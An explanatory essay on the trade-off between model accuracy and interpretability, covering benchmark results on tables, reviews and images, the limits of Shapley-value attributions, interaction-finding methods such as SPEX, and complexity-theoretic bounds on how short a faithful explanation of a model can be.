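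Even then, the loan officer learns which borrowers the model treated as similar but not why. The network still determines what counts as similar, and much of the accuracy comes from that. With similar numbers of neighbours, KernelICL is about 5 points more accurate than the ordinary nearest-neighbour method, which measures distance on the raw features. TabICL is also no longer among the strongest foundation models, so the accuracy given up to make the current leaders inspectable could be different. Miftachov and colleagues also mention GAMformer, in which a foundation model draws the curves of an additive model, so the result is readable even though the process that produced it isn't.

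### Product reviews

For text, *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) used models to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. The data covered four product categories with 10,000 reviews each, split equally among the five ratings, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

VADER, a fixed dictionary of positive and negative words with a few rules, classified 25% to 32% of reviews correctly. Logistic regression on word counts, weighted toward rarer words, reached 48% to 54%. BERT, a 2018 language model already adapted to product reviews, reached 54% to 56%. Its lead over logistic regression ranged from 2.0 percentage points for office products to 5.8 for phones.

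In the same comparison, Atrey and colleagues gave a neural network the same word counts as the logistic regression, and on average it did only 0.3 points better, so an opaque form added almost no accuracy by itself. BERT did better because it had learned from a great deal of other text and could take account of word order, which word counts leave out.

The gap of 2 to 6 points probably understates how much accuracy a readable model gives up today, because BERT is old and the researchers had removed punctuation and common words from the reviews, which hurts a model that uses words in context more than one that counts them. On the other hand, no model could get close to 100%, because when two customers have the same opinion, one may give three stars and the other four. A logistic regression with a weight for each of thousands of words is readable only in the sense that each weight has a meaning,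 since no one could work through the whole model from memory.

### Images and open-ended language

Hardly any accuracy gap can be reported for photographs and open-ended language, because there is no serious fully readable model to compare. An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for every pixel. Moving a chair slightly to the left changes thousands of pixel values, but it is still a chair, so no set of single-pixel curves can represent "chair". Some image models first predict concepts that people have named, such as wing colour, and base their decision on those, but an opaque network still has to predict the concepts from the pixels.

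Language is similar. A person can read a table of how often each word follows the previous two, and such a table can produce plausible phrases. But neither it nor any other model that a person can read in full can answer a question about a contract or write a working program. The systems behind chatbots can do both, which is a difference in kind rather than a few points on a shared test.

People might accept a sizeable loss of accuracy on images in exchange for an explanation. *HIVE* (2021), an evaluation of visual explanations, asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. The question was hypothetical, though, and participants' ratings of their own understanding of the method fell from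 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 once they saw how they had done on the task.

### What distorts the comparisons

Comparisons like these are easy to get wrong, often in favour of the model the researcher cares about. One earlier study reported that a new additive neural network outperformed the explainable boosting machine. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found the opposite and attributed the discrepancy to the earlier researchers having set the boosting machine's number of feature pairs to zero, which disabled one of its main strengths.

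Tuning and validation matter nearly as much. In TabArena's 2025 ranking, the top three models would all have fallen behind the fourth, CatBoost, if Erickson and colleagues had not averaged several tuned versions of each. Choosing settings on a single held-out sample, a common shortcut, made every model look worse than it was. It also favoured models that already average many models internally, such as random forests and boosted trees, over those that don't, such as a single decision tree.

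The data sets are often poor. Miftachov and colleagues took their 55 tables from TALENT, a collection of 300 data sets, of which only 39 passed TabArena's screening. Test sets can also be very small. On a set of diabetes records, KernelICL was right for 75.3% of patients and ordinary nearest neighbours for 68.8%, a difference of 10 people in a test set of 154.

The overall accuracy gap is hard to estimate. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, by Doohan and colleagues, covers 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on a total of 430 data sets. According to Burning Cost (2026), a website on insurance pricing, differences between papers accounted for 76% to 97% of the variation in relative performance, depending on the measure of accuracy. These differences may partly reflect the data, because each paper used its own data sets, about three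 on average, and some fields may suit neural networks better. The website therefore goes too far in concluding that the outcome depends mostly on who ran the comparison. Still, the variation between papers is a good reason to distrust any single comparison and to give more weight to benchmarks that test every model with the same procedure.

Interpretability lacks the clear definition that accuracy has, and researchers usually rank models on it by type. Atrey and colleagues went further than most by asking 20 experts to rate each type of model for simplicity, transparency and explainability, and combining the ratings with a count of parameters. The resulting score still mostly reflects the experts' opinions of each type. Because they divide the count by BERT's 183.7 million parameters, it adds less than 0.001 to the score of any other model, on a scale where BERT scores 1. The counts are also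 too low. The paper lists three parameters for logistic regression and 67,845 for the neural network, which would be right for models with two inputs, but these models had an input for every word.

Both sides of the debate long assumed that some types of model are more explainable than others. One side concluded that accuracy requires black boxes, and the other that simple models should be the default. By 2022, researchers had begun to ask people how explainable they found the models. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* reports a user study of five common algorithms on four data sets. In such studies, users' ratings have not followed the smooth curve shown in charts of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The algorithms fell into groups, with tree-based models rated the most explainable. On complex data, the differences in explainability shrank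 while the differences in accuracy grew. Users may not understand a deep tree trained on a complicated table, even if they can read it in theory.

### The pattern by kind of data

The accuracy gap depends on how much each input means by itself. A column in a table usually has its own meaning, and on tables the best readable models come within a few per cent of the error of boosted trees, though foundation models are now much more accurate than both. Single words reveal a good deal about whether a customer liked a product, so counting them gets within a few points of an older language model's accuracy. A pixel reveals almost nothing without its neighbours, and the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. An additive model leaves out these combinations, which hold most of the information in such tasks.

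## Feature interactions and the limits of tracing influence

Interactions between features help a model predict but make its predictions harder to explain. In an additive model, a feature's influence is a number anyone can look up. A bank's additive model might add 0.9 to the log-odds of default for a debt of $30,000, whatever the borrower earns. If the model also includes a term that depends on both debt and income, the same debt might add 0.9 for one borrower and 1.2 for another. Someone must then decide how to divide the extra 0.3 between debt and income before anyone can say how much the debt mattered.

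Feature interactions are one of the main reasons to think that strong models must be opaque. If a model's accuracy depends on many features acting together, a full account of a prediction would have to list all their joint effects, and there may be too many to list.

### Counting the possible interactions

One can write any model of n features as a sum of terms:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

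Here f₀ is the average output, fᵢ is the effect of feature i by itself, and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of features i and j beyond their separate effects. The sum continues through triples and larger groups up to a single term for all n features. An additive model stops after the single-feature terms, an explainable boosting machine also includes selected pairs, and a deep network can have every term.

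With 30 features, there are 30 single effects, 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 27,405 groups of four. Counting groups of every size, including the empty one, gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. A person reading one group per second would need 34 years to read them all. A document of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples.

These are counts of possible terms, and most of them could be zero in a real model. The argument from interactions therefore depends on how many terms matter in practice, which we can learn only by measuring.

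### Dividing an interaction between features

Most explanation tools avoid the long list by giving each feature one number. The best known, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which game theorists invented to divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine revealing a borrower's features one at a time, in random order, and noting how much each one changes the model's expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

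φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. Here v(S) is the expected output when one knows only the features in S, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly those features come before i.

The formula does not specify how to handle unknown features. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three conventions. If the bank knows only a borrower's debt, it can average over the incomes of borrowers with the same debt (conditional SHAP), average over the incomes of all borrowers (interventional SHAP), or plug in one reference income (baseline SHAP). The first two agree when debt and income are independent, but in general the same prediction can have different Shapley values under different conventions.

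Suppose a model has two inputs, each independently equally likely to be on or off. It outputs 1 if exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. In this case, the first is on and the second is off, so the output is 1. Before either input is known, the expected output is 0.5. Learning that the first is on leaves it at 0.5, since the second is equally likely to be on or off. Learning that the second is off then raises it to 1. In either order, the input learned first adds 0 and the other adds 0.5, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25, the average of its contributions across the two orders.

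Now take an additive model of the same inputs:

g(x) = 0.5 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(0.5 − x₂)

It also outputs 1 at (1, 0), and each input again has a Shapley value of 0.25. But the two models respond differently when the inputs change.

| Inputs | "Exactly one is on" | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the case to explain | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0), first input flipped | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1), second input flipped | 0 | 0.5 |
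| (0, 1), both inputs flipped | 1 | 0 |

Flipping both inputs leaves the first model's output at 1 and changes the second model's to 0. A user who saw only the two attributions could not tell which would happen.

Decomposing the two models into terms shows why they have the same Shapley values. In the first model, both single effects are zero and the pair contributes 0.5, while in the second, each input contributes 0.25 and the pair contributes nothing. When features are independent, the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among its members and adds the shares to their single effects, so the two can't be separated afterwards. An explanation that listed the pair's contribution separately would have distinguished the models.

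### A proof that attributions can mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that this kind of failure is widespread. Its theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own curve were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

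The user in the theorem wants to distinguish two ways a model might behave near a particular case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a borrower's predicted risk. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature varies continuously around the case, and some of the data used for the average lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to include models that behave either way inside the neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear shapes outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

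Then any rule for guessing the behaviour from the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the rule's success rates at recognising the two behaviours, each for the model on which it does worst. Flipping a coin gives 50% for both. The theorem says that no rule can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with income as the only feature. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the model's output minus its average output. Suppose two models both predict a 40% risk of default at an income of $20,000, but near that income, the predicted risk falls as income rises in one model and increases in the other. Adjusting the predictions for much richer and much poorer borrowers can give both models an average of 30%. Income then has an attribution of 10 percentage points in both models, so the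 attribution doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk.

This example has no interactions, so the theorem is about compressing a complicated function into one number, and a single bent curve is complicated enough for the problem to arise. Interactions matter because they make it harder to look at the function directly instead. The owner of an additive model can ignore the attribution and look at the curve for income, but in a model full of interactions, that curve is different for every combination of the other features.

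The proof allows for any model in the class, but training might rarely produce the ones on which the methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested how well the methods predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the case, such as taking its slope there, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, although the test concerned single pixels, which few users would ask about.

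The same paper's remedy is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose a hospital suspects that a network responds to a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray. If the network's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of networks that respond to a small change in those pixels, with no false alarms. That is practical for many models. But because features can interact, the number of runs needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

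Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that the theorem also does not apply to other forms of explanation. One alternative is to attribute the output to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups can succeed. Finding the right groups is difficult, however, because 30 features can form about a billion groups.

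### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

People can use a computer to search through the groups, so a better test of opacity may be whether a computer can answer questions about the model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one type of model as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering it for the first type belongs to an easier class of computational problems. The paper considers models that turn yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no decision. In the table, "fast" means that an algorithm can answer the question in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

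| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts to change to reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these facts alone guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| With some facts fixed, how many possible cases get a yes? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

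Interactions are a large part of why it is harder to find the fewest changes that would reverse a refusal in a network than in a linear model or a tree. In a linear model, each fact moves the score by a fixed amount, so a computer can sort the facts by how far changing each would move the score, then change them from the top until the decision flips. In a tree, it can work upwards from the leaves, recording the fewest changes needed to reach a different decision from each branching point. No such shortcut is known for networks in general, because networks can imitate any logical formula. A method that was fast for all networks would also quickly determine whether any formula can be made true by some setting of its variables, and nobody has found a fast way to do that.

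These results mostly support the usual ranking of models, and *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds the same pattern for how much of a case one could change without altering the decision. A computer can quickly get a close approximation of the count in the last row of the table for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for networks, so the two differ even though they look tied in the table. Depth seems to matter too. Using a finer measure of difficulty, and assuming a conjecture about it, Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

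Answering questions about a model can be fast relative to the model's size but still take a long time if the model is huge. A decision tree that determines whether an odd number of 30 switches are on needs 2³⁰ leaves, or about a billion, because every switch can change the answer, while a network can do it with about 30 neurons. For functions like this one, choosing a tree makes the analysis easier relative to the model's size, but makes the model much larger.

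### The cost of exact Shapley values

Computing a Shapley value for one of 30 features directly from the formula requires a sum over 2²⁹ sets, about 537 million. Some models allow faster algorithms, but they are not always the readable ones. According to *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for logistic regression, even when the inputs are independent. Marzouk and colleagues show that computing exact interventional and baseline values takes polynomial time for boosted trees, which are not readable. They prove that computing even baseline SHAP, the simplest kind, is hard for neural networks.

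The hardness result for logistic regression depends on which output is being explained. The predicted probability is a curved function of the weighted sum of the features, so all the features interact on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale the model is additive, and each Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. A bank could therefore avoid the problem by explaining log-odds instead of probabilities. This kind of computational hardness is a poor guide to whether people can understand a model.

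The convention for unknown features can affect how hard the values are to compute as much as the type of model does. Marzouk and colleagues find that for a single decision tree and a finite data set, interventional values are easy to compute, while conditional values are NP-hard. For random forests that decide by majority vote, the values are hard to compute under all three conventions, but for forests that average numerical outputs, they are easy to compute under two of them.

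### Why worst-case hardness may not matter

A hardness result means that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm works for every model of a given type. The models an algorithm fails on may be ones that a mathematician built to encode a puzzle, and a network trained on loans or photographs may behave much more regularly. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work.

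In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) tested this on trained networks. Their algorithm starts with the collection of all sets of features and calculates lower and upper limits on the network's output across them. If the limits are far apart, it splits the collection into the sets that include a chosen feature and the sets that don't, and calculates new limits for each half. When the limits for a group coincide, the algorithm doesn't need to examine the sets in that group individually.

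One algorithm found the exact Shapley values for a network that recognises handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 squares. There are 2⁶⁴ sets of squares, more than 10¹⁹, but the algorithm took only 34 seconds because the network's output was the same for very many of them. After 25 seconds, the algorithm's limits on the values were already close enough to show the pattern.

Results on tables varied more. For a table with 25 features, computing the exact Shapley values took about five minutes. For one with 60 features, the algorithm took 13 seconds to bound each value to within 10% of the network's output, but ran out of time or memory before reaching 1%. On three other tables, all with fewer than 60 features, it could not produce useful bounds. Running time depended on the network's behaviour as well as the number of features, as one would expect if worst-case hardness applies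 to some real models and not to others. The networks were also small, and even exact Shapley values have the defects that Bilodeau and colleagues identified.

### How many interactions real models use

For tabular data, the success of additive models with pairwise interactions suggests that interactions among many features seldom matter much. On the TabArena benchmark, CatBoost, whose trees can combine many features, had only a small lead over the explainable boosting machine. The newer foundation models have a bigger lead, but their scores don't show whether it comes from interactions among many features or from better estimates of interactions among a few.

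Language ought to be a harder case. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time credit "never" and "fails" with making the review positive, though each is negative by itself. To find such combinations, SPEX hides different selections of words, records the model's output for each, and writes the output as

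f(m) = Σ F(S) × (−1)^(number of words in S that m keeps)

where m is a selection of words to keep, the sum runs over all sets S of words, and F(S) is the strength of the term for that set. In this form, the "exactly one is on" model needs just two terms, 0.5 for the empty set and −0.5 for the pair.

A long review has too many sets of words to try them all. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large, and chooses its selections using an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each large term leaves a distinctive pattern of pluses and minuses across the outputs, and the decoder identifies the set of words that would produce it.

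Kang and colleagues used R² to measure how well the recovered terms predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random selections per text. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. They treated words as features in film reviews and sentences as features in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

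| Text | Terms SPEX used | R², single effects only | R², with all pairs | R², SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.59 | too many to fit | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 79 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

For short reviews, pairs of features capture nearly all the variation in the model's output, but HotpotQA needs larger groups. On its shortest texts, adding triples raised R² from 0.63 to 0.77, and adding groups of four raised it to 0.84. In the longest reviews, 82 terms out of more than 10³⁰⁰ possible ones accounted for 71% of the variation. That is strong evidence against the idea that every prediction depends on an astronomical number of interactions. The other 29% could come from a few large terms that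 SPEX missed or from many small ones, and a short explanation could capture it only in the first case.

Recovering the terms takes a lot of computation. For the longest reviews, SPEX ran the model about 43,000 times to explain one output. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of ten by using a pattern in the terms. When a group of words has a large joint effect, the smaller groups left after removing one word usually have large effects too. In two tasks, more than 80% of these smaller groups were also among the largest terms. Boosted trees are good at learning functions with this structure, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's outputs on versions of one text with some words hidden. It then calculates the trees' terms, which is easy, and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to match the trees' full accuracy in classifying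 reviews and matching captions to images.

Interaction terms can help a person check a model. For example, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle and not accounting for the change. This diagnosis is more useful, but it still depends on a person's interpretation of a list of words.

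The same approach works on a model's internal parts. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which move information between tokens, as features, and measured the model's accuracy on history questions with different heads switched off. The model stayed more accurate when they accounted for interactions in choosing which heads to remove than when they scored each head separately. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the effect in the later layers, so testing one component at a time may become less reliable deeper in a network.

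All these results warrant caution. The models were small by current standards. Random selections hide about half the words on average, so a high R² mostly reflects how the model treats text with many words missing, which may differ from how it treats ordinary sentences. ProxySPEX does worse when large interactions lack the smaller ones that usually accompany them. Both papers acknowledge that people find interactions harder to read than single scores, and a list of 200 overlapping groups of words is hard to take in.

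The terms also describe only one text. Another review has different words and interactions, so studying the first list would not let a user predict the model's rating of the second review. Each output can therefore have a short explanation even if the whole model has none. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes a similar distinction for functions whose output cannot change too steeply. For these functions, the length of an explanation that holds everywhere can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, while an explanation of a limited region can be much shorter.

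## Proofs that complete explanations cannot be short

Even if a list of a model's interactions would be impossibly long, some other kind of explanation might be short. To rule that out, a proof has to cover every form an explanation could take, including formulas, diagrams and plain English. Two papers attempt this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object or computes a function. One measures the complexity of models and their explanations, and the other measures the complexity of the correct outputs.

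A one-line program can print "01" a million times, so that string has a low Kolmogorov complexity even though it is two million characters long. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because short programs are scarce. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs at least 10 bits shorter, so such programs can print fewer than one in 500 of those strings. Changing the programming language alters a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but mathematicians can still prove theorems about it.

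### One input where a simpler explanation fails

Rao treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a function g that a person uses in place of f. In his complexity gap theorem, he proves that if the Kolmogorov complexity of g is lower than that of f by more than a constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

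The theorem applies to any explanation that could be written as a program. But it guarantees only that one that is too short will differ from the model on at least one input. If a bank's model uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each borrower, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. An explanation could match the model on all but one of them, and that one might never occur. The difference could also be trivial, such as a predicted risk of 30.1% instead of 30%.

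What a user needs to know is how much error a given length of explanation must have. Rao defines a curve for this:

ε(k) = lowest error of any explanation with a complexity of at most k bits

The curve never rises as k increases and reaches 0 by k = K(f). Its shape depends on how one measures error. For a model that answers yes or no, the worst-case error is 1 if the explanation is wrong about any input, so the curve stays at 1 until the explanation is as complex as the model and then drops to 0. The average error might fall close to 0 at a much smaller k.

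Rao also proves a theorem of diminishing returns, that beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. But he doesn't determine that length, and the statement is trivially true once the error has reached zero. The theorem therefore gives no information about explanations shorter than the model, which are the ones people want.

He gets a larger error for random functions, which assign yes or no to each combination of n facts by coin flip. He states that any explanation shorter than almost 2ⁿ bits must be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. This result is too strong, because the proof multiplies the number of short explanations by the chance that any one of them fits well, and this product is small only for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. Standard results on lossy compression imply that about 0.19 × 2ⁿ bits are enough to get three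 quarters of the outputs right. An explanation about a fifth as long as the full table of outputs can therefore be right 75% of the time, even for a model with no pattern. A model that predicts new cases well must contain some pattern, which should make it easier to summarise than a random function.

### Explaining a region or the whole model

Rao contrasts local and global explanations of functions whose output cannot change too steeply. Suppose the bank's model uses ten features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the predicted risk changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between borrowers. One can explain the model everywhere to within 5 percentage points by dividing each feature's range into 32 parts and listing one risk for each of the 32¹⁰ (about 10¹⁵) resulting cells. But a single number is enough to explain the model for all borrowers within a distance of 0.05 of one applicant, because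 their risks differ from the applicant's by at most 5 points.

The long list is one way to explain the model, and there may be shorter ones. Rao also claims a minimum length for explaining any function of this kind, but the claim fails for a model that always predicts a risk of 30%, which one sentence explains completely. A weaker claim is true of functions that have either a small bump or a small dip in each cell, chosen independently. There are far more such functions than short programs, so most of them need a very long explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models resemble these functions. Rao also shows that the length depends on how the data vary. If the ten features of real borrowers were so closely related that they varied in only two independent directions, roughly a thousand cells would be enough.

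Rao's claim that local explanations can be short is weaker than it looks. He states that their length grows only with the logarithm of the size of the region. His argument works if the region is so small that the model's output is nearly constant. For larger regions, his program looks up a separate value for each part of the region, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. An applicant who wants to know what would reverse a refusal is asking about a region where the output changes, and the theorem does not establish that an explanation of such a region can be short.

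### Performance plus explanation length

Suzuki and Wang relate the length of an explanation to the model's performance, which Rao's theorem leaves out. Unlike the limits on Shapley values, their result covers every form of explanation. They consider models that, like chatbots, assign a probability Q(y | x) to each possible output y for an input x. They measure performance by log-perplexity, −log₂ Q(y | x), which is low when the model gives the correct output a high probability. A completely faithful explanation is a text from which some fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate all these probabilities to any desired precision.

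The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. The possible outputs sit side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a stretch as wide as its probability. A point inside a stretch, written as a binary fraction, then identifies the output. An output with probability 1/1,024 takes about 10 binary digits, and any output takes at most four digits more than its log-perplexity.

Now combine the explanation, those digits and a fixed decoding program. The decoder uses the explanation to recalculate the probabilities, lays out the same line, finds the stretch that contains the point and prints the output. Together they make up a program that produces y from x, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. If E is the length of the explanation in bits and C(y | x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output given the input, then

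−log₂ Q(y | x) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

The logarithm of E accounts for marking where the explanation ends, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Averaging over inputs and their correct outputs gives the main result that, apart from these small terms, expected log-perplexity plus expected explanation length is at least the expected complexity of the output given the input.

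Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The correct outputs are complex, even given the inputs.
- The model performs well, so its log-perplexity is low.
- A person can interpret the explanation, which requires it to be short.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

They recommend giving up the last one, because chatbots have to work in complex settings and nobody wants a bad model or an unreadable explanation.

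### How much length the inequality requires

The inequality is correct, but it matters only if the complexity of the output is much greater than the log-perplexity. An output's complexity can't exceed its length by more than a constant, because a program can contain the output and print it. A reply of 500 words has about 2,800 characters, or 19,600 bits at seven bits per character. So for that prompt, the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than the reply. A person could read 500 words in about two minutes at 238 words per minute, the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite.

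The requirement is usually lower still. Suppose an ordinary compression program can shrink the reply to 7,000 bits, and the model's log-perplexity is 2,800 bits. The minimum length for the explanation is then at most about 4,200 bits, or around 100 words. This inequality therefore doesn't rule out a 100-word description of everything a chatbot might reply to a prompt, with exact probabilities, though nobody knows how to write one.

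The constant weakens the bound further because it is negative and includes several times the length of the interpreter. An interpreter that could turn an explanation in English into exact probabilities might have to be as large as a language model. The constant would then be much larger in magnitude than the complexity of any single reply.

Suzuki and Wang anticipate the objection that log-perplexity might be close to the output's complexity. They answer with a case in which the only correct output is a long string with no pattern. A model that always produces this string has a log-perplexity of zero, so a faithful explanation has to contain the whole string. This proves that the required explanation can be arbitrarily long, but few tasks resemble this case. A model that should output 1,000 fair coin flips is at the other extreme. Its typical output has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but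 the log-perplexity is also about 1,000 bits, and "flip a fair coin 1,000 times" is a complete explanation.

Chatbot replies are somewhere in between, since many replies would be acceptable and some of their complexity comes only from which one happened to appear. Suzuki and Wang show that the inequality gives no minimum length if complexity is replaced with entropy, which measures that unpredictability. They give no figure for realistic text or images and see little hope of computing one. They call it a "hypothesis" that no short program could write good text, and they base it on how long text generation performed poorly before large language models.

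Applying the inequality to many questions at once makes a better case for the conclusion. A list of a million yes-or-no questions about unrelated facts can be treated as a single input, and the list of answers as a single output. If nobody could work out the answers from one another, the output has a complexity of about a million bits. A model that answers every question correctly and with near certainty has a log-perplexity close to zero, so any complete explanation of it needs about a million bits, or at least 25,000 words. With a billion such facts, the explanation would need at least 25 million words, which would take about 1,800 hours to read. A model that correctly answers enough unrelated questions therefore can't have a short complete explanation, but neither can an encyclopedia, which people don't usually call a black box.

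### Short descriptions that explain nothing

A complete description can also be short and still useless to a reader. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. AlphaZero is a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. The rules of the game and the training algorithm are simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than any person.

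A program containing the rules, the training code and the random seed would reproduce every weight in such a network, provided the computer did the arithmetic the same way each time. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most the length of that program, however many weights the network has. The program has an explanation error of zero by Rao's definition. But a chess player who read it would not learn why the network picks one move over another, and could predict the move only by repeating the training.

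Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for interpretability but not sufficient, so the example doesn't contradict their theorem. It does show that a network's size is a poor guide to the length of its shortest description. They calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits per parameter, while a person reading day and night could read only about 4 billion bits in a year. This shows that the weights are too long to serve as a readable explanation, but it does not rule out a shorter complete explanation. For a language model, the training program would also have to include the training text, or some way to reproduce it, so it would shorten the description much less.

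Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture the difference because it doesn't include how long a program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues give another example, Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict any pattern from the rules, but one with limited computing power does better by learning which shapes appear and how they move and collide. A catalogue of those shapes is longer than the rules but greatly reduces the computation needed. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By analogy, a good explanation of a network may be longer than the network's shortest description if it makes the network's behaviour quicker to work out.

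### Explanations that shorten proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this saving directly. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights. If researchers understand the algorithm, they should be able to prove how accurate the network is without running it on every input.

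Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer and a single attention head, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. The networks learned a simple algorithm. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The largest number usually gets most of the attention, so it becomes the output.

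The researchers then wrote 102 kinds of proof. Each combines a mathematical argument that holds for any weights with a calculation on the particular network's weights. The calculation gives an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

| Kind of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
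| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| "Cubic": check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| "Sub-cubic": also use the algorithm to avoid checking all of those | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest approximations of two parts | 2²¹ (2 million) | 28.3% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network. The second uses how the attention head averages what it reads. To cover the input 12, 40, 7, 25, for example, it checks simpler inputs such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. If the network is correct on all such simpler inputs, it must be correct on the original. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 points.

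The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with a simplified description, such as "attention depends only on the size of the number". The description is nearly true, but the proof must allow for the worst possible effect of whatever the description leaves out. The proven accuracy therefore falls, although the network's actual accuracy is unchanged. Even 28.3% is far above the 1.6% expected from guessing.

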